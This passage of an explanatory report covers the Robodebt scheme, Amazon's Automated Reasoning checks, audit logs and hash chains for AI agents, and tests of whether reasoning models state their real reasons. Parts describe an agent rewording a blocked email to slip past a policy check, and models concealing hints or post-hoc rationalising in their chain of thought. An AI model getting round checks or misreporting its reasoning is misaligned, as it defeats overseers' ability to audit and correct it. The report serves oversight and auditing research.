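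The department filled the gap with an average, which in effect made recipients prove that they owed nothing. How to treat an unknown fact is itself a legal question, and programmers should take the answer from the law. British nationality law resolves the doubt in favour of an abandoned baby. Australian law required the department to establish a debt, but the software presumed one. The commission called the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place", in a passage of its report quoted by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia. Some internal legal advice had gone further and was based on the assumption that a debt calculated this way meant the recipient had failed to report a change in income, which could lead to a penalty.

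LSJ reports that the department used averaging before Robodebt, but fairly seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement. Automation made these estimates the usual evidence of a debt.

People could successfully challenge their debts without stopping the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. A single such decision should have prompted the department to look for everyone whose debt came from the same rule. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020.

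By then the department had raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department had collected more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, and that the government and the victims settled for 1.2 billion dollars in 2020. The commission published its findings and 57 recommendations in July 2023. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" and found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

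After Robodebt ended, questions remained about how the agency had calculated income. In February 2023 the agency, by then called Services Australia, told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about a problem with "income apportionment", a different method it had used to calculate benefits until the law changed on 7 December 2020. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) describes the ombudsman's investigation of how the agency and the Department of Social Services responded to doubts about whether that method had been lawful. The tribunal had already sent some debts back for recalculation.

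## Checking a model's answer against a written policy: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A rule engine decides a case itself. Many companies instead let an LLM answer questions from customers or staff, and want to check each answer against their written policy before sending it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched Automated Reasoning checks for this purpose in August 2025. The service checks what a chatbot writes, not what AI agents do. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends it for rules on mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits, and for companies that need auditable answers.

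### From a policy document to rules

A customer starts by uploading a document such as a staff handbook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues on the team that built the service, describes the next steps. The software splits the document into passages, and an LLM turns each passage into variables and rules. Each variable, such as the number of months an employee has worked, has a description in plain English. Each rule is a logical statement about the variables, written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. The software then combines the rules from all the passages and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, more than most people would be willing to check one by one.

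Someone who knows the policy is supposed to correct the rules before the chatbot goes into use. The service can display the rules as if-then sentences, and it warns of contradictions between them. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, it also produces a "fidelity report", which links every rule to numbered statements in the source document and scores the policy for coverage and accuracy. To test the rules, the service generates situations that they allow, such as an employee with two months of service who is eligible for leave. The reviewer gives each one a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and AWS asks for an explanation of what is wrong so that the software can try to correct the rules. Reviewers can also enter a question, an answer and the result they expect. The customer then saves a numbered version that nobody can change, so an auditor can later find the rules that applied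 to a particular answer.

When the chatbot answers a question, several LLMs separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. Each translation contains premises, usually the facts in the question, and claims, usually the answer. If enough translations agree, an SMT solver compares the claims with the rules. The service reports the result but does not block anything. The customer's own software has to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

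### Three answers about parental leave

Suppose a company has this policy: "Full-time employees with more than 12 months of service may take parental leave. Employees with 12 months of service or less may not." In SMT-LIB, where `=>` means "if ... then" and comes before the two parts it connects, the rules are:

```
Rule 1: (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligible)
Rule 2: (=> (<= tenureMonths 12) (not eligible))
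```

An employee writes that she works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months. The chatbot answers that she can take parental leave. To check this, the solver takes the rules, her facts and the opposite of the answer:

```
(assert (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligible))
(assert (=> (<= tenureMonths 12) (not eligible)))
(assert (and isFullTime (= tenureMonths 18)))
(assert (not eligible))
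```

These four statements cannot all be true, because rule 1 makes her eligible. The answer follows from the rules and her facts, so the finding is "valid". To check whether an answer contradicts the rules, the solver replaces the last statement with the answer, `(assert eligible)`. The table shows both checks for three employees who all received the answer "Yes, you can take parental leave".

| Facts in the question | Can "eligible" be true? | Can "not eligible" be true? | Finding |
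|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full-time, 8 months | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

The answer to the employee with eight months of service breaks rule 2. The other employee did not mention her hours, so the chatbot's "yes" is correct only under the unstated assumption that she works full-time. "Satisfiable" is therefore close to "undecidable from the record". The chatbot can ask about her hours, or it can answer "Yes, if you work full-time", which is valid.

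The two rules also fail to cover a part-time employee with 18 months of service, though most readers would take the policy to mean that part-time staff cannot take parental leave. If the chatbot tells that employee "no", the finding is only satisfiable. An example that An and colleagues gave to LLMs in their tests has the same problem. The policy gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, a chatbot grants it to someone with three months, and the chatbot's answer is labeled invalid. But an if-then rule, the form AWS recommends, would not settle whether that person is eligible. The finding would be invalid only if another rule excluded people with less than a year of service.

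### The evidence behind each finding

Each finding comes with evidence that the customer can store. AWS lists these main types:

| Finding | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and the rules | The rules that prove it and a scenario in which it is true |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | The rules it contradicts |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | One scenario of each kind |
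| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other, or the rules conflict | The conflicting rules |
| Ambiguous translation | The LLMs disagreed about what the text means | Up to two competing readings, with scenarios that show how they differ |

Two further findings cover text that is too complex to process and text that matches none of the policy's variables. If an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst individual finding. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim.

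The scenarios can reveal a possibility that an LLM overlooks. In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent, for a total of $35.75. A chatbot therefore tells an older visitor with $35.40 that this is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, accepted that answer. The solver found that the visitor could buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using credit cuts the discount to 25 percent and raises the pre-tax price to $38.125, but the visitor then pays $9 for the credit and $23.125 in cash, or about $35.34 with tax. The finding was satisfiable, and the service returned one scenario with the credit and one without.

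AWS advises customers to log the rules and scenario behind every valid finding. If they also keep the translation into logic, an auditor can replay the solver's step exactly or confirm it with other software. Running the LLMs again may produce a different translation. A valid finding is no evidence that the chatbot used those rules to reach its answer, since it may have guessed.

### Where errors can enter

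The solver's step is exact, so apart from software bugs, a wrong finding comes from an error in translating either the policy or the question and answer. AWS makes this distinction and acknowledges that the LLMs' translations may contain errors.

AWS illustrates the problem with a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". Suppose the school's policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. The LLMs record that the student has a note, and the rule allows late submission with a note, so the solver correctly finds the claim valid. AWS expects the finding to list the fake note among the text that the LLMs could not translate, but an application that reads only the verdict will miss it. A missing variable can therefore be worse than a missing value, because the service reports a definite result when it should report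 that it cannot determine one.

The school could add a variable for whether the note is genuine. But then a student who just writes "I have a doctor's note" would get a satisfiable finding, unless the school wrote in the variable's description that the LLMs should assume notes are genuine. The service cannot check the note in either case. It takes the user's facts as given, so an employee who falsely claims 18 months of service also gets a valid finding unless the company compares the claim with its own records.

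The LLM can mistranslate a policy when a rule and its exceptions are far apart in the document. An and colleagues found this with Ryanair's refund policy. An early passage rules out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later one allows them in special circumstances, such as denied boarding. The LLM turned the early passage into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot told a passenger who had been denied boarding that a refund was due, the two rules conflicted and the service returned the finding "impossible". The conflict exposed the mistake only because the LLM had also encoded the exception. Without the exception, the service would have called the correct answer invalid. The policy was also unclear about whether passengers could get a refund for a five-hour delay if they still travelled, a question that software cannot settle for the airline.

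Some encoding errors cause no conflict. Suppose the leave policy said "at least 12 months" and the LLM still produced the two rules above. The chatbot could wrongly refuse someone with exactly 12 months of service, and the check would report that answer as valid. Every test with 8 or 18 months would still pass. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that give the expected verdict but differ in meaning from a reference translation. Of the 950 LLM translations in their test set, 260 had this error. They prove that when a correct and an incorrect translation give the same verdict, the verdict alone is not enough to tell them apart. They then trained an LLM to judge translations by comparing them with the original text. Given one correct and one incorrect translation, it scored the correct one higher about 96 percent of the time, compared with 86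 percent for a method based on agreement among five translations. Five of the paper's eight authors work for AWS.

Amazon's service also relies on agreement, since by default all three LLMs must support the same translation before it can count as valid or invalid. This catches many misreadings, but the LLMs may all misunderstand a vague description in the same way, and the service would then report full confidence. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a similar limit. The researchers translated Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English and into logic again, then used a solver to compare the two logical versions. If the versions differed, at least one translation had changed the meaning, but the researchers caution that two versions can agree and both be wrong.

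### What "up to 99%" measured

AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" but does not name a test. AWS repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest published result is in the team's paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues' *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), which first appeared three months after the launch. It reports "soundness" above 99 percent, a different measure from accuracy.

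An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. They tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Service found the answer valid | 169 | 10 |
| Service gave another finding | 962 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4 percent. But its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent. It approved only 15 percent of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. If the advertisement is based on this test, the phrase "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is misleading.

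A service can score high on soundness without any skill at checking answers. One that never approved anything would score 100 percent, and one that approved everything would score 99 percent if the chatbot was right 99 percent of the time. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors caution, but defend it because approving a wrong answer can do more harm than sending a correct one to a person for review. That is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but the bank then needs enough staff to review many correct answers.

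A more informative measure is the number of incorrect answers approved, which was 10 of 558, or 1.8 percent, for the service. An LLM judge, with three verdicts required to agree, approved 30 incorrect answers but also 366 correct ones, more than twice as many as Amazon's service. The service approves so few answers largely because it requires the translations to agree. Without that requirement, it approved 27 incorrect and 317 correct answers.

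Rewriting can recover some rejected answers. Using policies from six businesses, the team let an LLM revise its answers in response to the findings. After three rounds, the share of answers that the service itself judged valid had risen from 9 to 46 percent.

Nobody had corrected the policies in the main test, so correcting them might improve the results. After people spent several hours correcting the Ryanair policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 incorrect answers, down from two. These results are encouraging, but a service that wrongly approved one in ten incorrect answers would still have a 15 percent chance of approving none of the 18. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while making their corrections, and only about a third of the tests were new.

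No one independent of Amazon appears to have published a test of the service. Almost all the paper's authors work for AWS, and the test set is not public. The team made the incorrect answers by editing correct ones, for example by removing a condition, and concedes that real LLM errors may look different. Customers can run their own test with mistakes their chatbot has made.

### Refinement tools and use in regulated work

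In June 2026 Amazon added two tools that correct policies automatically, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). One finds the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. The other rewrites variable descriptions so that fewer translations are ambiguous.

The first tool makes the tests much more important, because it may change a correct rule to match a wrong expected result. If no test covers an employee with exactly 12 months of service, no test result will lead the tool to correct a rule that treats that employee wrongly. The service has also been able to generate test questions and answers since November 2025, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced. If the service has misread the policy, the generated answers may repeat the mistake,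 and a customer who accepts them without reading them may miss it. It would be safer for someone who knows the policy to set the expected results and to withhold some tests from the tool so that they can be used to check its work.

Accounts of the service in regulated work come mainly from Amazon and its partners. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes a system developed with the consulting firm PwC for electricity and other utilities. The system checks AI-generated outage plans against the utility's policies and has them rewritten if the finding is invalid or satisfiable. Amazon claims faster responses and better accuracy but gives no measurements. A summary of a later Amazon post, AWS News' *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026), reports that Amazon's logistics division cut an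 engineering review from eight hours to minutes and that the carmaker Lucid Motors cut financial forecasting from weeks to less than a minute. These are company claims about speed, and a regulator would also need to know how many of the approved answers were wrong.

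## Audit records for AI agents

An AI agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a database or an email account, and takes several steps to finish a task. Because an agent can do harm by acting, an auditor needs a record of what it did as well as the stored question and answer.

*DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two purchase requests that both end in "APPROVE". In the first run, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid purchasing policy, gets a reply from the budget system and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the second, the alert is out of date, the budget system does not reply in time, and the approval comes from an informal override. If the company keeps only the requests and the answers, the two runs look the same.

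### An email sent on the second attempt

Nian and colleagues use the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company's log shows that the agent read the records and sent the email. But it omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked, and that a person approved the reworded version.

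The missing steps affect what the auditor should conclude. The agent may have tried to remove the sensitive data and overlooked some of it, or it may have reworded the email so that the check no longer detected the data. Whoever approved the second email bears more responsibility if they knew about the block than if they saw only that email and had no reason to be suspicious.

### Five conditions for an audit

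Nian and colleagues set five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict, and propose ways to measure each. Suppose the agent's run had six relevant actions: reading the records, querying the outside service, submitting the first email, submitting the second, the employee's approval, and sending. The log contains only the first two and the last, each with a time and the tool's name.

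| Condition | Measure | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows what happened | Share of relevant actions in the record | 3 of 6 |
| It shows the context | Share of phases in the record | 2 of 5 (gathering information and sending, but not the first attempt, the second attempt or the approval) |
| An auditor can check the policies | Share of policies that the record can settle | 1 of 3 (no emails after 6 pm, but not the rules on approval or on which records the agent may read) |
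| It shows who was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain from the tool's user back to the person who gave the task | 0 of 6, because the log does not name the employee |
| The evidence is trustworthy | Protection on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (digitally signed) | 0, if the log is an ordinary database table |

Each of these conditions has a second measure. For the first, it is the share of necessary details retained for each recorded action. This log would score badly on that too, because it omits the text of the email and which customers' records the agent read.

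The auditor cannot calculate most of these shares from the log alone, because finding that three of six actions are missing requires knowing that there were six. Researchers know the total in an experiment, but a company would need a second source for it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for phases. If a log contains no approval, nobody may have approved the email, or nobody may have recorded the approval. They suggest that the software could mark the start and end of each phase.

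A run counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on every condition, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. A high score can also mislead, because a log that records 99 percent of an agent's actions may omit the one in dispute.

### One missing field

Suppose the company's policy requires a person to approve any email with customer data before it goes to an outsider. The log format has a field for the recipient and one for the text, but none for approval. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable from the record if it requires a field that appears nowhere in the relevant entries. Their proof is short because they define a policy as decidable only if the record contains every field it requires.

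Two runs show why this definition makes sense. In both, the agent sends the same email with customer data to the same outsider at the same time, but a person approved it only in the first. The log format has no place to record the approval, so the two logs are identical. A checker that reads only the log must therefore give both runs the same verdict, although only the first complied with the policy. Either definite verdict would be wrong for one of the runs, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable from the record".

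The field missing from the format affects every other policy that depends on approval, such as rules on payments or deleting files. If the format had the field but the software had left it blank once, only that email would be in doubt.

The definition is slightly too strict for some policies. If the log shows that an email contained no customer data, the company's policy allowed it, whether or not anyone approved it. An unpaid fee settled the licensing case in the same way. The proposition holds when the verdict depends on the missing field.

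Pang and colleagues tested what can happen when a checker ignores such a gap. They created 40 cases in which a tool had timed out but the record did not show it. A program that compared only the recorded structure of each run with that of a normal run classified all 40 as harmless. In a larger test with 300 deliberately inserted faults, the correct verdict for 90 was "unresolved". The program recognised none of these 90 from the structure alone, 60 when it also had the conditions for repeating the run, and all 90 when it also had the verification results.

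### Evidence from the authors' own tools

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results. In the first, a source code scanner found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the LLM without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

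This evidence is indirect, because a security flaw is not a gap in a log. The number of real flaws may also be much lower than the number of findings, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the program, it marked 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the false-positive rate may differ for the six projects. The researchers do not report a similar check for those projects.

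Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record in each case. Excluding the time a reviewer takes, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for only 1 percent of them. This hardly matters, because an LLM typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. In the email case, it would have recorded the block and the approval as separate events. It does not record the full chain of responsibility when one agent delegates work to another.

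The last set of results concerns auditing when the logs are missing. The researchers made each agent's choice of words follow a faint statistical pattern, which someone with the key can detect in the finished text. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, its score for identifying agents fell to 21 to 24 percent, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time. The other methods' low scores suggest that the measure was stricter than picking the right agent from the group, but the result is still too weak to assign blame.

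This method also works only if the company built the pattern into its agents beforehand. It can suggest who wrote the disclosed sentence, but not whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues note that all the evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not yet fully audited a working system. The Aegis result is the most useful of the three because it shows that an agent can keep detailed records without slowing down noticeably.

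### A hash chain with three entries

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it without leaving a trace. Many designs therefore use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. If anyone alters the text, its hash almost certainly changes. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

The example below uses a hash simple enough to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number that represents the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 100.

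| Entry | Its number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check blocks first email | 314 | 100 × 31 + 314 = 3,414 | 414 |
| 2. Employee approves second email | 271 | 414 × 31 + 271 = 13,105 | 105 |
| 3. Agent sends second email | 585 | 105 × 31 + 585 = 3,840 | 840 |

Suppose someone rewrites entry 1 to hide the block, and its number becomes 320. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 420, but the stored hash is 414. If the forger also changes the stored hash to 420, the second entry's hash of 105 is wrong, because it should now be 291. The forger then has to replace every later hash, which changes the last one from 840 to 606. Anyone who wrote down 840 beforehand can tell that the log has changed.

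With the simple hash, a forger could replace 314 with 1,314 and still get 414. Real systems use much stronger functions. The software library that accompanies *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, a paper from Brown University, uses SHA-256 as its standard function. Nobody knows a practical way to make such a replacement with SHA-256. The library's checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the first entry that does not fit.

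The chain also reveals the removal of entry 1 or 2, but not of entry 3, because the two remaining entries would still fit together. The Brown paper says that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this works only if the auditor knows the last hash or the number of entries from another source.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the policy check blocked the first email without writing an entry, the chain would begin with the approval and pass every test. The mail server's records would not help, because a blocked email never reaches the server. The chain also cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start, such as an approval that nobody gave, because the hashes show only whether an entry has changed since it was recorded.

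The chain also fails if the forger controls every copy, because they can rebuild all the hashes and nobody else has the old ones for comparison. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe a design for hospital agents in which the hospital itself keeps the log. They claim "tamper evidence, not absolute immutability", because a chain alone cannot stop a privileged insider from truncating or replacing the log.

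The Brown paper suggests digital signatures and regularly sending a hash of the log to an outside timestamping service. A signature stops a forger without the signing key, but not an insider who has it. The outside hash works against both, but only for entries made before the company sent it. Neither method can show whether someone changed the log before it was signed or hashed.

### Three designs for the record

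Several researchers have published designs for what to store, and these differ mainly in what a single record describes.

| Design | One record describes | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University library | An event in the development or use of a model | Time, actor, type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, details, and two hashes |
| Decision Event Schema | A decision | Context, logic, decision boundary (such as a threshold), indicators of quality, any human override, and times |
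| Brain API | A choice between alternatives | Request, policy versions, context, candidates, chosen plan, rejected alternatives with reasons, and the reason for the choice |

The Brown library is designed to show which model a company was using and who authorised it. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The log would show the model version, the prompt template and the person who approved the chatbot's release. A small command-line program lets managers record approvals and exceptions, and the reasons for them, in the same log as the technical events.

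This design would leave large gaps in the email agent's record. It includes an event for a triggered safeguard, so it could record that the check blocked the first email. But Nian and colleagues point out that it follows the life of the model rather than the individual run, and its event types do not cover retries or work that one agent delegates to another.

The Decision Event Schema comes closer to the decision trace in the licensing example. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes the schema's six groups of fields and rates systems by how many they fill without extra logging. The ratings are five for a rule engine, three for a system that combines rules with machine learning, one for a machine-learning model with a human reviewer, and zero for agents.

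These are one author's judgements, not measurements. By "agents" he means systems in which several agents delegate tasks to one another, so the single agent in the email example might do better. Even in those systems, he thinks extra logging could partly recover two of the six groups, the context and the times. He considers human overrides unrecoverable because nobody has defined each agent's authority along the chain of delegation. Aegis had its main weakness in the same place.

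*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a record that also covers the options a system did not choose. Suppose a compliance officer asks an agent to prepare a report on European data. One available service is in the United States, so a rule on where the data may go excludes it. An ordinary log would show which service produced the report. The Brain API record would also name the excluded service and the rule.

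Chernov tested a prototype on rules for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers. The comparison was with an admission log, which records whether the system accepted or rejected one proposed change and why. He asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

| Question | Brain API record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
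| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an alternative that complied? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor work out the decision again? | Yes | No |

The six-to-two result is weak evidence about the quality of the two records. Chernov chose the questions, and most of the ones the log cannot answer are about alternatives, which an admission system never receives. None of the questions is about what information the system had at the time. The prototype does not store that information, although Chernov's own definition of the record requires it, and the prototype stores the request only as an identifier.

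The last question was tested on ten decisions, and all ten could be reproduced. The test only requires the auditor to pick the highest-ranked option among those marked as compliant and compare it with the recorded choice, so it would still succeed if the software had wrongly marked an option as compliant. To find that error, the auditor needs the rules and the original facts.

Recording rejected alternatives is nevertheless useful for agents. If the email agent's record had included the first email and the rule that blocked it, the auditor could have compared the two versions. The test involved no LLM agents, so it does not show how well the design would work with them.

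### Traces written by the code that decides

A programmer who writes the decision code and the logging code separately can change one and forget the other. Suppose a program scores each email from 0 to 1 for customer data and blocks it at 0.5 or above. If someone raises the limit to 0.8 but doesn't update the log message, the log will still show 0.5.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, avoid this by generating both parts from one policy file. The resulting code might look like this in simplified form:

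```
if score < limit:
    record("send", score, limit)
    send(email)
else:
    record("block", score, limit)
    hold(email)
```

The program can write "send" only if it has taken the branch that sends the email, and it records the limit it used in the comparison. If someone changes the policy file and generates the code again, the decision and the trace change together. The trace therefore cannot describe a different path from the one the program took. The nationality program had the same advantage, because its explanation came from the rules it had just applied.

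This guarantee depends on the generator working correctly and on the company running the code it produced. It also covers only the decision. If the mail server fails just after the program writes "send", the trace shows the correct branch even though the email was never sent.

The inputs may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an LLM into ignoring its safety rules. If the detector gives a real jailbreak a score of 0.05, the program lets it through and writes an accurate trace, even though the decision was wrong. The email agent could cause a similar error by spelling out account numbers in words that the detector does not recognise.

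Solozobov describes the same problem in fraud detection. A payment that would score 0.85 with complete data scores 0.62, too low to trigger a review, because the customer's recent transactions are missing. The trace accurately records the data the system received, so an auditor has to compare it with the original source to find the mistake. The auditor may never have a reason to look, because a missed fraud looks like a normal payment, whereas a customer whose payment is wrongly blocked will probably complain.

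The trace also doesn't show why the LLM reworded the email. The agent may have written down a reason, but it may not be the real one.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

If an agent takes 20 steps per task and logs 5 kilobytes per step, 10,000 tasks a day add 1 gigabyte to the log. Storing a gigabyte costs little, but each day's log contains 200,000 entries, and an auditor needs software to find the few that matter. Processing also takes time. When Pang and colleagues increased the number of cases in their system from 500 to 5,000, the median processing time rose roughly in proportion, from 0.8 to 8.9 seconds.

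A company can save space by recording some decisions in less detail. The Decision Event Schema has three levels of record: a light one with only the required fields, a middle one with a shortened account of the logic and context, and a full one. But a company can't know in advance which decisions someone will dispute. It could keep full records for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or making a payment, and lighter ones for routine searches.

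Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of the email agent contains the customer records the agent read and both versions of the email, so anyone who breaks into the log gets the same data the agent disclosed. The log also shows how quickly each employee approves requests, which an employer could use to monitor staff. The Brown paper recommends storing as little personal content as possible, restricting access to the log and recording who reads it.

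By default, the Brown library stores hashes of requests and responses instead of the full text. If someone later produces a copy of the email, the hash can show whether it matches the original. But nobody can recover the email's text from the hash, so if no copy survives, nobody can determine whether the policy on customer data was followed.

A hash chain also makes deletion harder. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include legal claims. If an entry in the chain contains the text of an email, deleting that text breaks the chain just as a forgery would. The company can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate file and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the file without affecting the chain.

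The hash may still reveal the deleted item. If the item was a phone number, someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the item before hashing it, store that number with the item, and delete both together. A lawyer would still have to decide whether the remaining entry counts as personal data, since the time and other fields may identify someone.

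Deletion also removes evidence. Before deleting the email, the company could record that the email complied with the policy, but a later auditor could not check that verdict. Nian and colleagues mention redaction and restricted access as possible compromises but have not established which methods would leave enough evidence for an audit. Until someone does, a company has to base the deletion date on how long people usually take to discover and dispute a harmful action.

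## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision

An agent's log may contain everything the LLM wrote before it acted, including its reasons, but those reasons may not have led to the action. This matters to a lender that must by law give the real reasons for a refusal, and to a bank that has to justify investigating a customer. Researchers mainly use counterfactual tests to check whether the stated reasons led to the action.

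### Why written reasoning is only evidence

Many LLMs write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The model calculates its answer from both these steps and the original file, so anything in either can affect it. For example, a postcode in the file can push the model towards "refuse" even if none of the steps mention it.

Researchers can alter a model's reasoning steps to measure how much they affect its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a mistake in a step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which steps stopped affecting the answer 70 to 85 percent of the way through the reasoning, and another in which models had settled on an answer before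 writing any reasoning. In the second study, the reasoning was in effect a post-hoc explanation, even though it came before the answer.

### Planted hints

Another common test plants a hint in the question. Suppose a model normally answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the tester adds that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models trained to reason at length. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, those models disclosed the hints they had used in no more than about 20 percent of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this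 question" while using one.

Results for newer models vary widely. A 2026 study by Young tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites this study and also cites other work in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

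Whether a model discloses a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar difference between incorrect and correct hints across more than 20 models. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which required a model both to mention the hint and to use it. A model that works out the right answer by itself does not need to use a correct hint.

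According to the post, several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and all the GPT and Gemini models tested, show users only a summary of their reasoning. If a company stores a summary that omits the postcode, an auditor cannot tell whether the full reasoning omitted it too.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Agents also get information from emails, databases and other tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose the influence of these sources. They used 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, and 5,000 prompts containing clues to the user's preferences.

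One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt includes information about the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the LLM must infer the preference. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers counted an influence as disclosed only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the preference was not enough. They then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without such a statement:

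```
unreported share = share of answers that follow the preference
                   × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)
```

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and it appears as a stated reason in 20 of those 50, the unreported share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30 percent of all answers.

Pooled across the models, between 43 and 58 percent of answers followed the preference, depending on how it was presented. All 15 models disclosed the influence less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The unreported share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. An agent that reads a customer's file through a database query receives that information through a tool, so tests that plant hints in the user's message probably overstate how much its reasoning discloses.

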